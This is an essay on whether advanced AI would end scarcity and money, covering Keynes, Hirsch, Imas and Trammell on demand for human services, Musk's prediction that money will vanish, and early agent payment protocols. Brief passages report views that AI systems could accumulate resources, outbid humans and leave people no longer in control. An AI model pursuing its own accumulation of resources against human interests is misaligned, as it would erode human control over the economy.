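*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that scarcity "might largely disappear as a source of conflict", though it cites Tyssedal for the opposing view. Cheap energy and metals would probably remove some reasons for war. But countries also fight over particular pieces of territory, such as a city that two of them claim, and machines cannot produce more of these.

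## Whether human wants can be satisfied

Even if machines can't multiply everything, scarcity could still end in the way Robbins allowed for, if people had all they wanted. Economists have long disagreed about whether that could happen, and the best-known optimist wrote almost a century ago.

### Keynes's prediction

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs would lift them above other people. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, since a rise in the general standard of living also raises the standard a person has to beat. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would rather spend their remaining energy on "non-economic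 purposes".

Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He thought people would still want a little work to feel content, so he suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes was right about incomes. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year over the long run, which puts it at about 6.7 times its 1930 level. He had assumed there would be no major war or large rise in population, but incomes grew this much despite both.

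He was wrong about working hours. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, they stopped falling in the 1980s, and private-sector employees in the United States still average about 34 hours a week. Someone earning today's average income who was content with the 1930 average could, in principle, work only about five hours a week.

*Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the distribution of income, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after 1980. That probably explains part of the failure, but many well-paid people could afford to cut their hours and don't. Employers also rarely offer five-hour weeks. Keynes asked when people would have enough of what they already wanted, but gave little thought to what they would later want, such as antibiotics, air travel and phones, which in 1930 were unavailable or too expensive for almost everyone.

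### Positional goods

Keynes set relative needs aside, but the economist Fred Hirsch put them at the centre of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch argued that as people get richer, they compete more for positional goods, which growth can't supply to everyone. More output can't give every house the best view or every runner first place. He compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

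Education can work like this. Suppose 100 people apply for ten good jobs, and employers choose the best-qualified. If only ten applicants have degrees, a degree is a big advantage. If all 100 have one, employers may start asking for a master's degree, and 90 people will still miss out. The applicants may have learned something useful, but the extra study hasn't created more good jobs.

Machines can make such contests more expensive without settling them. Suppose two companies are fighting a lawsuit, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal effort. Each has a 50 percent chance whether both use one AI lawyer or both use 1,000. But once both use 1,000, neither can go back to one alone without its chance falling to about 0.1 percent. A contest like this could absorb any amount of computing power and leave both sides no better off. Real lawsuits may be less wasteful,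 since beyond some point the evidence matters more than the number of lawyers.

People can also create more contests. Someone who will never be rich by her country's standards may be the best singer in her choir, and may care more about that. This makes relative needs easier to live with but doesn't help much when thousands of people want the same house by the sea.

### Imas's relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks the desire for things that others can't have could keep people in work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, an essay of April 2026, starts from the assumption that machines can produce nearly everything people now produce. His argument then goes as follows:

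1. Automated goods get cheaper.
2. The same money buys more, so real incomes rise.
3. Richer people don't buy proportionally more of everything. They shift their spending towards things they want more of as they get richer.
4. Many of those things are valuable partly because a human provides them, so spending and jobs move there.

Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes live performance, handmade goods, teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. Machines could take over much of the work in these jobs. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to AI, but patients might still pay more to hear the result from a person. *What will remain for people to do* calls this kind of barrier to automation a "preference limit". Baumol's cost disease would then strengthen the shift, since human services would become expensive compared with automated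 goods.

The third step depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. If real income grows by a factor G and the elasticity is e, then

new share of spending = old share × G^(e − 1)

Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on human services, and their income grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 1.5, the share rises to 32 percent. With an elasticity of 1 it stays at 10 percent, and with 0.5 it falls to 3 percent. (An elasticity of 1.5 couldn't last forever, because human services would take up the whole budget once income had grown a hundredfold.)

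History offers some evidence that income has a large effect on what people buy. About 40 percent of American workers worked in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the savings elsewhere. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) separated the two causes of such shifts, which are changes in relative prices and changes in what people buy as they get richer. It used household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries since the Second World War. Rising incomes accounted for most of the movement between sectors within countries, and Imas puts the share at over 75 percent.

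This is good evidence that people change what they buy as they get richer, but much weaker evidence that they want other people to provide it. The study's broad sectors are agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include banking and software as well as nursing. The model also assumes that the effect of income on what people buy never fades, and nobody has been able to check that at ten times today's incomes.

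Household spending fits Imas's claim more closely. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

His other example is Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that touches such as handwritten notes on cups persuaded customers to stay longer. But a coffee machine can't yet do everything a barista does, so customers may have missed good service more than human company.

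### Experiments on exclusivity and human-made art

Imas also has a psychological reason to expect a high income elasticity. If people want something partly because others can't have it, making everyone richer won't satisfy them. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested whether people have this desire.

In the first experiment, 118 people at a university could buy a specially designed T-shirt. Each person bid the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid more than that price bought the shirt at the price drawn, so nobody could gain by lying about what it was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar some people from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some people couldn't.

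In a later experiment, which was online and anonymous, 100 people said what they would pay for an art print if all of them could buy it, and if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median rose from $4 to $6, an increase of 50 percent, though Imas's essay describes this too as nearly doubling. When others were shut out, 53 percent of participants offered more and 22 percent offered less.

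A third experiment helps explain why. Some participants knew that the people who might be excluded wanted the print at least as much as they did. These participants bid more as the number of people at risk of exclusion rose. Others knew that those people wanted it no more than they did, and exclusion had no significant effect on their bids. This makes it less likely that people simply took exclusion as a sign of quality.

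The sums were small, but people bid real money. The experiments support Hirsch more directly than Imas, though, because they didn't test whether people cared who made the T-shirt, and a factory run by robots could also produce a limited edition.

Imas's further work with Graelin Mandel addresses this gap. People bid on physical art prints described as made by either a human or an AI. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work feel reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. He later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that exclusivity made no difference to the AI prints. The discrepancy matters because, at 21 percent, exclusive machine-made goods would keep almost half of the exclusivity premium that human-made goods have.

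Other experiments have found a preference for human work, though how much people will pay for it is less clear. Columbia Business School describes a study with 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. Participants generally couldn't tell them apart, but they valued art labeled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labeled as human-made. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the paper on the study, found that some of this bias remained when the AI had only helped a human artist. If patients felt the same way about medicine, a doctor who relied on AI for everything but the conversation might lose some of the premium that Imas expects.

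People can also act differently from how they say they feel about AI. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they gave up just as much money and working time to finish it. Almost 40 percent said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI's story than for a human's. MIT Sloan reports another study in which people favoured content they knew a human had made but showed no aversion to AI content.

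Nearly all of this evidence concerns art and writing, where people have unusual reasons to care who made the work. Far more people work in nursing, childcare and teaching, and experiments with prints are little help in predicting whether parents would pay extra for a human teacher once machines taught better.

### Trammell's argument from new goods

Phil Trammell accepts that human services could in theory take up almost all spending, even if people liked them only a little. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, he describes a person whose satisfaction is

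N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods she has, and L is the amount of human services, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can never give her more than N units of satisfaction, and human services never more than 1, however much she has of either.

Suppose N is 10, L stays at 1, and K grows from 10 to 100. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings. As she approaches the limit, another machine-made good adds almost no satisfaction, so its price falls faster than the quantity grows. The second column below shows that human services then take up a growing share of her budget. In the third column, inventors keep creating new kinds of machine-made goods, so N grows as fast as K.

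| Machine-made goods (K) | Share spent on human services, N fixed at 10 | Share spent on human services, N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Trammell thinks the future will look more like the third column. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people had horses, cheese and yurts, and very few sang for a living. The economists could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses and cheese they could use, while a song would still take a singer just as long. They would then have expected the share of spending that goes to songs to rise towards 100 percent. A thousand years later that share is still close to zero, largely because people invented cars, phones and many other things that no number of horses could replace. In the United States, the arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes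 up 1.1 percent of GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6 percent.

Brand names show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although only one company can make it. As people bought more soda, rival companies invented new drinks instead of just making more of the old ones. Likewise, a human singer or barista might offer something nobody can copy and still lose customers to something else.

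Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people would turn down many films even if the tickets were free, because they have better things to do. If machines produced far more absorbing entertainment, people could turn down free concerts by human musicians too. Trammell expects most people eventually to prefer a driverless taxi to one with a human driver, even if the human's ride were free.

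Computing doesn't fit Trammell's argument well. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but Jones and Tonetti found that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000. People kept finding new uses for computing, but not fast enough to offset its falling price. Trammell himself, on Patel's podcast, restated Moore's law as the value of computation halving every 18 months. If other machine-made goods followed this pattern, their share of spending could shrink as their quantity grew, as Imas expects.

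AI may be reversing the trend. Patel points out that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though newer chips were better and far more computing power was available. With better models, the same chip could do more valuable work. This is what we would expect if Trammell is right, but the price could also reflect a temporary shortage of chips.

Imas replies that performers are too narrow a comparison. Education, care, hospitality and the other services he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also points to today's billionaires, who spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and meals that people prepare for them.

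In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replies that billionaires show only how people behave when they are rich and can buy today's goods. A medieval lord with 40 times the average income could hardly have predicted the budget of an American who earns $40,000 today. The lord might have spent much of his money on servants, but the American is more likely to spend hers on a car, a phone and a washing machine. Hubmer also finds that richer households at any one time buy more labour-intensive goods, but labour's share of income still fell as the whole country got richer. He attributes the fall to technology that created new uses for capital.

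Trammell has the better argument about the long run, because Imas's household data compare rich and poor people who can buy the same things, and an intelligence explosion would change what there is to buy. But the history of nursing and teaching doesn't settle the matter. No machine could do that work, so nobody yet knows how many patients and pupils would choose a human if they had a real alternative.

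Some things would stay scarce whether Imas or Trammell is right. People would either compete for other people's time, as Imas argues, or keep wanting new machine-made goods that are still expensive, as Trammell does. In an interview recorded by Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy that produces only horses. Even an infinite supply of them would leave a person worse off than a middle-class American today. By the same reasoning, someone with unlimited amounts of everything on sale in 2026 might still envy an ordinary person in 2100.

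### Wealth as an end in itself

Some people might keep accumulating wealth after they had everything they wanted to buy. Keynes called the love of money as a possession a "somewhat disgusting morbidity" and hoped that a richer society would stop admiring it. He also described a "purposive" man who cares only about the distant results of his actions. Such a man, Keynes wrote, loves his cat's kittens instead of his cat, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever.

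A small number of such people could end up with most of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with 1 percent of it and reinvest nearly everything, so that their wealth grows by 10 percent a year. Everyone else is content to spend more, and their wealth grows by 2 percent a year. The accumulators would own half of all wealth after about 61 years and nine-tenths after about 90. The economy would then produce mostly what they wanted, which might be more robots and data centres instead of concerts.

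Trammell thinks people with these preferences have always existed but haven't taken over because they die, and then their children squander the money or their foundations spend it. Longer lives could remove this check, and so could trusts managed by AI according to the founder's wishes. Patel sees signs of the same preference in Mark Zuckerberg, who could take far more money out of Meta to spend on himself but prefers to let the company invest it.

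Imas answers that most people who pursue wealth want admiration, and that rich industrialists have often built libraries. If people had enough of what capital produces, the return on investing would also fall, giving the rich more reason to spend. But Patel points out that robots could eventually build more robots without human labor. A person who wanted a larger fortune than anyone else could then keep investing without employing anybody, and two such people could compete indefinitely.

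AI systems might want wealth too. Patel argues that AI systems and companies that reinvest as much as possible would grow faster than the rest and come to control more of the economy, even if few reinvested that much at first. Imas concedes that he sees no reason to expect an AI with its own interests to prefer dealing with humans. These systems could keep resources scarce by outbidding other buyers, without violence or dishonesty.

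Generosity, like greed, could keep people wanting more. Keynes expected that it would still be reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. Trammell imagines a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. If each new mind is as valuable to her as the last, she will always have a use for another chip. So even if nearly everyone else had enough, a single rich buyer with unlimited wants could keep energy and computing power scarce.

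### What data would decide between them

Imas says that economists lack even basic data on how demand for most services responds to price, and that the main American database of the tasks in each job is poor and rarely updated. He proposes asking people to choose between versions of the same service, for example a medical appointment handled entirely by machines and one in which a human does a single task, such as explaining the diagnosis. Repeating this for each task and each service would show where people pay for a human and how much. The choices should involve real payments, because what Abel and Johnson's readers did was so different from what they said they would do.

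Such a survey would measure preferences at one moment, but Trammell's objection is about how they change as new goods appear. To answer him, researchers would have to follow the same kinds of households for years and record how much of each rise in income went to human services, to older machine-made goods and to goods that hadn't existed before. The results would favour Imas if the share spent on human services kept rising even where machines offered a cheaper and better alternative, and Trammell if most of the extra money went to new products.

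Markets where people and AI compete directly could provide evidence sooner. Stanford GSB describes research on an online image marketplace that sold only human-made images until December 2022, then began accepting AI images with a label. The data cover more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 artists and other producers. Similar data on tutoring, therapy or childcare would be even more useful, because far more people work in those fields and customers have more at stake.

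## What money does and whether abundance would retire it

The best-known argument that AI will make money obsolete comes from Elon Musk. It depends on an optimistic answer to Keynes's question. Musk thinks people can want only so much, and that machines will soon produce more than that.

### Musk's argument

In December 2023, Musk told the investor Cathie Wood that money is essentially a "database for resource allocation" (Fortune, 2023). In a November 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called it a database for allocating labour and predicted that in the long term "money disappears as a concept". He repeated the prediction in a conversation at a conference in March 2026. It made news again in June, when the host posted a clip and Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status*, pointed out that Musk had just become the world's first trillionaire.

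Musk gave a date in July. "Money won't matter in 2036," he told The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says 'Money Won't Matter' in 2036*. Across these interviews, the strongest version of his argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want money only for the goods and services it buys.
2. Those goods and services come from labour, so money is really a way to direct other people's work. A trillion dollars would be useless on a desert island because there would be nobody to pay.
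3. AI and robots will do the work, including the work of mining materials and making more chips, solar panels and robots.
4. Human wants have a limit, and the machines will reach it.
5. Money will then have nothing left to allocate.

OpenAI once gave its investors a more cautious version of this idea. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, which advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". One reason was that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. That admission of ignorance is much easier to defend than a prediction for 2036. OpenAI has since moved towards ordinary finance. Its page *Our structure* says that all shareholders have held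 the same traditional kind of stock since October 2025, and doesn't repeat the warning. The nonprofit that controls the company will also receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, a condition that assumes dollar prices will still mean something in 2040.

The second step of Musk's argument is weaker than it looks because labour is only one of the things people trade. Money is useless on the desert island because there is nobody to trade with. Suppose a second castaway arrives, each of them has a robot that does all the work, and the newcomer owns the only spring. The first castaway still has to offer something for the water. Today, much business income already goes to the owners of capital rather than workers. Musk's 2023 wording, which described money as a way to allocate resources in general, was better. If that description is right, money would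 still have land, energy and chips to allocate after machines replaced the workers.

Musk's own numbers also don't reach the fourth step by 2036. In *Elon Musk* (2026), an episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he called a tenfold larger economy in ten years a fairly comfortable prediction, and said an economy a thousand times today's size would probably satisfy every want people could think of. At a tenfold increase per decade, the economy would reach that size in 2056. To get there by 2036, it would have to double every year, starting now. Plenty of people already earn more than ten times the world's average income, and money still matters to them.

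### Falling prices and the quantity of money

Economists usually start from an identity called the quantity equation:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V (velocity) is how many times a year people spend the average dollar on newly produced goods, P is the average price, and Y is the quantity of goods sold. Both sides measure total spending in a year.

Suppose an economy produces only bread. It has $1,000 in circulation, people spend each dollar five times a year, and bakers sell 2,500 loaves a year. Total yearly spending is $5,000, so a loaf costs $2. Robots then raise output to 25,000 loaves. If the amount of money and the rate at which people spend it stay the same, total spending is still $5,000, and a loaf costs 20 cents. Savings of $20 that would have bought ten loaves now buy a hundred.

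This is deflation, a fall in the general level of prices, and it makes each dollar more valuable. With output a thousand times as high, a loaf would cost a fifth of a cent and the $20 would buy 10,000 loaves. Money becomes useless for buying bread only when the price reaches zero, which happens when people have all the bread they want and making more takes nothing from any other use.

Musk expects deflation too. The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* quotes him describing inflation as "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". It objects that the value of money also depends on how much of it people want to hold, which in effect means that Musk leaves out V. If output rose tenfold over ten years with M and V fixed, prices would fall by about 21 percent a year. Cash would then gain about 26 percent a year in purchasing power, which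 would give people a good reason not to spend it. If they held on to their money for twice as long, V would halve and a loaf would cost 10 cents instead of 20. People might therefore want money more during Musk's deflation than they do now, at least for a while.

But a central bank doesn't have to allow the deflation. In the bread economy it could increase the money supply from $1,000 to $10,000 as output grew, and a loaf would still cost $2. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2 percent. If output rose tenfold in a decade, M would have to grow by about 28 percent a year to meet that target, again with V constant. The new money might not be enough if people hoarded it, but the central bank could issue more.

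According to The Economist's *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, Musk proposes that governments "issue people cheques", and he is right that this needn't cause inflation if output grows fast enough. The Mises Institute essay argues that the cheques must be for the transition, since nobody would need one if money didn't matter. That seems fair, but the transition would then have to be over by 2036.

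Average prices could stay stable while individual prices changed a lot. Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on housing, and goods become ten times cheaper relative to housing. If a central bank kept an equally weighted (geometric) average of the two prices constant, the price of goods would fall by about two-thirds and the price of housing would more than triple, so money would still matter to anyone looking for a flat.

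Musk also thinks that deflation would help with the American government's debt. The interviewer on the November podcast suggested that interest rates would fall to zero and make the debt a smaller problem, and Musk agreed. But under the quantity equation, deflation would not shrink the debt relative to income. If the bread economy's government owes $5,000, its debt equals one year's total income. After a tenfold rise in output with M and V fixed, total income is still $5,000, so the debt still equals a year's income. It falls to a tenth of a year's income only if the central bank prevents the deflation. Even at zero interest, borrowing would not be cheap while prices fell by 21 percent a year, because each dollar repaid would be worth more than the dollar borrowed.

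Part of this can be tested soon. In November 2025, Musk guessed that within about three years the output of goods and services would be growing faster than the money supply. Lichtenberg reports that Vinod Khosla also expects falling prices, but with five years of rapid productivity growth and cost cutting before the "deflationary decade". Neither forecast requires money to disappear, and a decade of deflation would show that people were still using it.

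### Money as memory

Musk's description of money as a database resembles a serious theory in economics. Narayana Kocherlakota, who later ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, developed it in a technical paper, "Money Is Memory", and a simpler companion article, "The Technological Role of Fiat Money" (Kocherlakota 1998). He argues that fiat money, which has no use of its own, lets people do things they otherwise couldn't because it helps them keep track of who has given what to whom.

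In a small village, people can remember who has contributed what. Suppose Ann bakes bread and wants fish, Ben makes shoes and wants bread, and Carla catches fish and wants shoes. No two of them can swap, but if everyone can see what everyone else does, Ann gives Ben bread, and Carla gives Ann fish because she knows Ann has done her share. Anyone who takes without giving gets nothing next time. Andolfatto (2011) explains that people find it harder to keep track of each other's contributions as the community grows. A banknote can serve as the record instead. Carla no longer needs to know anything about Ann, because the note is evidence that Ann gave somebody something.

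Kocherlakota tested this in three standard kinds of economic model. In one, young people produce goods for the old and expect the next generation to do the same for them. In another, travellers pass each other and never meet again, and in the third, strangers meet at random. In each, he replaced money with a complete record of all past transactions that everyone could see. People could still reach any allocation of goods that they could reach with money. For example, a retired woman wouldn't need savings to buy dinner if the young cook could see that she had fed someone in her own youth.

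This suggests that money could disappear without abundance. Ann, Ben and Carla aren't rich, but they can do without money because they have enough information about each other. AI might be able to supply the same kind of information to billions of people. A system that recorded every contribution and every purchase could in principle replace money in a poor world as well as a rich one. Musk relies on abundance, but his database argument would be stronger if he made this point.

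People may not want such a system. Kocherlakota showed that the old allocation would remain possible, but not that people would settle on it. They would also have to agree on what a given history entitles someone to. If the record were just a total of each person's contributions minus what she had taken, it would be a bank balance, so the society would still be using money.

A complete record would also end the privacy that cash allows. The American Institute for Economic Research gives the example of a lecturer who takes a student's payment and spends it in a coffee shop, which learns nothing about either of them. Some economists treat this anonymity as a defect, since a banknote can't show whether its owner earned it or stole it. But if access to coffee depended on a complete record, whoever controlled the record could refuse coffee to people for their opinions.

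The theory also explains what abundance would have to achieve to make money unnecessary. Nobody records how much air each person breathes. If every good were as plentiful as air, there would be no reason to record who had consumed what, and no need for money. If only bread and shoes were that plentiful, people would stop keeping accounts for them but would still need a way to decide who got the flat overlooking the park. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, raised the same problem after the November podcast, asking who would get the larger home in the better location.

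### Comparing, saving and not knowing the future

The idea that money is memory mostly concerns money's role as a medium of exchange. Money is also a unit of account, which can be useful even when people pay for very little. Suppose a town's robots can restore an old theatre or reopen a railway line to the coast this year, but not both. To compare the projects, the residents need a common measure of what each would use up and what each is worth. Whether a sufficiently capable AI could make the comparison without prices is a separate and much older debate.

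Prices also let people show how urgently they want something. Electricity might be nearly free over a year but scarce on a windless winter evening. If everyone pays nothing, a hospital and someone heating a swimming pool have equal claims to the electricity unless somebody sets a rule. The Daily Economy points out that queues, quotas and official decisions don't remove this kind of scarcity and can make it harder to see.

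The same article calls uncertainty perhaps the most decisive argument against the end of money. Producing more doesn't remove risk, and complex systems create new kinds of risk. People will therefore still want insurance, credit and ways to pass risks on to others, all of which need a common unit for measuring what people owe each other.

This is a good argument, but it depends on scarcity more than it seems to, because uncertainty about things that anyone can replace for free gives nobody a reason to hold money. If a storm destroys someone's house and robots can build an identical one by the evening at no cost to anyone, she has little use for an insurance payment. But if the house stood on a beach that has washed away, the payment would help her compete for another beach.

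The most important uncertainty is about what will be scarce. Someone in 2030 might reasonably expect food and clothes to become free by 2045 but have no idea whether she will then want a flat near her grandchildren, a trip to orbit or a human nurse. She could secure all three now, at three times the expense, or save something that most sellers will accept later and choose when she knows more. This flexibility is worth more when the future is less predictable. Musk calls the future a singularity because nobody can see what comes after it, and that unpredictability is a reason to hold money, or at least some general claim on resources.

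Cash might not be the best such claim. If the robots broke down, tinned food would be more useful, and if they made their owners very rich, shares would be. Beddoes told Musk she wasn't sure that the people who bought shares in his companies thought money wouldn't matter. Musk has said that his fortune consists of percentages of companies, not money in a bank account. That distinction would matter even more after an intelligence explosion, because people could still own companies even if the world stopped using dollars.

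### Four meanings of "money won't matter"

Musk tends to move between a strong claim and a weaker one. In the November interview he said that money would disappear, then that its relevance would decline dramatically, and then that he wasn't sure people would have it. At least four outcomes could fit his words:

- Money disappears. Either nothing is scarce, or people share out whatever is scarce by some other means.
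- Money matters less in daily life. Most things are free or nearly free, and people pay only for a few that aren't.
- Money changes form. People stop using dollars and use something else, such as units of energy.
- Machines do most of the paying. People rarely handle money, but AI systems and the companies that own them use it constantly.

The second outcome needs only abundance, which makes it the most plausible of the four if AI does transform production. In some ways it has already begun, since people in many countries use parks, libraries and search engines without paying each time. Taxes or advertising still fund these services, so money remains just as important even though users don't see the payments. A robot taxi could likewise be free to passengers while the taxi company still had to buy cars, electricity and the right to use a crowded road.

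This is still very different from the first outcome, because every dollar would still matter even though people would need money for fewer things. A family that no longer had to pay for goods might spend everything it saved on outbidding its neighbours for a house in a good location.

### Energy as a currency

When Musk imagines money changing form, he has energy in mind. In the November interview he called it "the true currency" and said that power generation would probably become the de facto currency. In February 2026 he was replying to a post about solar-powered computers in orbit, which the post's author thought could reach 16 million terawatts within 30 years. Sen (2026), in *In Musk We Trust?*, quotes his reply that the system would use "just mass and energy" instead of dollars. At the March conference he put it in terms of AI, which he expects not to use human currency and to care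 only about "wattage and tonnage". (A watt measures the rate at which something supplies or uses energy, so a currency would more likely use kilowatt-hours, the unit on an electricity bill.)

Claims to kilowatt-hours would be money if people quoted prices in them, accepted them as payment and saved them for later. Those are the three functions of money that textbooks list, and gold coins once served all of them. Benzinga's *Economy Will Be Measured in Energy, Not Money* describes Musk's idea as a system that prices scarcity in energy and mass. Pricing scarcity is what money is for, so a switch to energy would replace the dollar without making money obsolete.

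Musk's best reason for the switch is that "you can't legislate energy". A government can create dollars in a database, but generating more electricity takes power stations. The switch would therefore protect savers from a government that issued too much money, which is also the traditional case for gold. In 2023, though, Musk said that fiat money worked fine as long as governments didn't meddle with it too much.

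Energy has several defects as money, though. A kilowatt-hour at noon in the Sahara is not worth the same as one on a January night in Oslo, so sellers would have to specify a place and time. Storing it takes batteries. As Andolfatto notes, using a commodity as money also ties up something that people could otherwise consume or use in production. Energy saved in a battery, for example, isn't available to run a factory. Paper or electronic money ties up almost no resources.

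The most serious defect may be that energy would lose value as technology improved. Nikhil Kamath, the podcast's host, asked Musk how energy could store wealth if solar satellites made it free and abundant. If a flat costs a million kilowatt-hours and cheap solar film then makes energy ten times cheaper relative to flats, the flat will cost ten million, and savings held in kilowatt-hours will buy only a tenth as much housing. Musk replied that nobody can really store wealth, only numbers that influence what other people do. That may be true of a whole society, which can't consume next year's output today, but it doesn't help someone saving for a flat.

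Using mass as a currency alongside energy creates a further problem, because traders would need an exchange rate between the two. A useful rate for copper would depend on how badly people or machines need it and how hard it is to get, which makes the rate a price. Einstein's equation E = mc² can't supply that rate, because it equates a kilogram of anything with about 25 billion kilowatt-hours, and nobody would pay that much for a kilogram of copper. Measuring by mass would also treat a tonne of sand the same as a tonne of caesium.

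An announced switch could cause inflation, the opposite of what Musk predicts. If people believed that sellers would refuse dollars from 2036, nobody would want to hold any in 2035, so people would try to get rid of theirs in 2034. Dollars would change hands faster, pushing up prices. If dollars instead lost their use because everything had become free, there would be no such panic, because their owners would lose nothing.

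### Payments between machines

AI systems have begun to make payments, so far mostly in human currency. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets one program pay another over the web. An agent asks a server for something, such as weather data, and the server replies with a price. The agent then sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The server checks the payment and sends the data. The exchange can take seconds and cost a fraction of a cent, too little to be worth charging to a credit card.

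Google announced a different system in the same year, the Agent Payments Protocol. A person signs a digital instruction that sets out what her agent may buy and on what terms, so that a shop can check that she authorised the purchase. It works with cards and bank transfers as well as stablecoins. Neither system has introduced a new unit of account. The agents that OpenAI's researchers use also run up bills in dollars, and the chips and electricity they run on are priced in dollars too.

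People designed these early systems for their own purposes, so the systems are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would choose. Kocherlakota's theory is more useful here. AI systems could keep far better records than people can, and agents that fully trusted a shared record might manage without money, as the villagers did. But a record is only useful if it stays attached to the agent it describes. An agent with a bad history could be deleted and restarted under a new name, and someone could create a million agents with no history at all. Payment on the spot has an advantage among such agents because it doesn't depend on knowing their histories.

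Whether money would still be needed probably depends more on how many separate owners the machines have than on how intelligent they are. A single AI system that controlled every mine and factory would still have to choose between uses of its copper, but it would have nobody to pay. If thousands of companies each owned some of the machines, the companies would have to trade with one another, and they would need money or a very good substitute.

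Musk seems to expect something closer to the first case. He said in November that once AI and robots can mine materials and turn them into chips, solar panels and more robots, they complete a cycle and "decouple from the monetary system". Part of this already happens inside large companies. In a car factory, for example, the paint shop doesn't pay the body shop for each car. A company that made everything it needed could grow for a long time while buying very little. The Mises Institute essay predicts the reverse, because more complex production creates more opportunities for trade and so makes money more essential. Either can happen, depending on whether automation leads companies to specialise or to do everything themselves. Even a company that did everything itself would need land, permits and a way to pay its taxes for as long as governments could enforce their rules.

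In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of the July interview, Musk says that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years. If he is right, and AI systems have no use for human labour or currency, people will be able to spend their dollars only on what other people still have for sale.

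## Whether a superintelligent planner could replace prices

If a superintelligence could decide without prices whether a town's robots should restore its theatre or reopen its railway, money might disappear even though theatres and railways stayed scarce. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether a government planning board could make similar decisions without prices.

### From Neurath to Hayek

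The argument began in Vienna after the First World War. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Otto Neurath thought the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy, and that money would become unnecessary. He proposed "calculation in kind", in which planners work directly with tonnes of coal, hours of labour and numbers of flats. He had a chance to try it when he ran the central planning office in Munich in 1918 and 1919.

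Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 with "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth". Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, break his argument into three steps:

1. If nobody can privately own mines, machines and factories, there is no market for them.
2. Without a market, they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are.
3. Without such prices, planners can't tell which of the many things they could build are worth what they use up.

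Railway tracks illustrate the third step. Suppose platinum made better rails than steel. An engineer could confirm that platinum rails would carry trains, but only a price, or something like one, would show that the platinum is far more valuable elsewhere. Without attacking the aims of socialism, Mises argued that its citizens wouldn't know what to build even if they were selfless.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. People would still spend money in shops. The board would set a price for steel, then raise it when warehouse stocks ran down and cut it when they piled up. This removes the market for steel but keeps prices and money, so it does little to support Neurath. In an essay from the late 1960s, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and suggested that a computer could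 solve the equations in under half a second.

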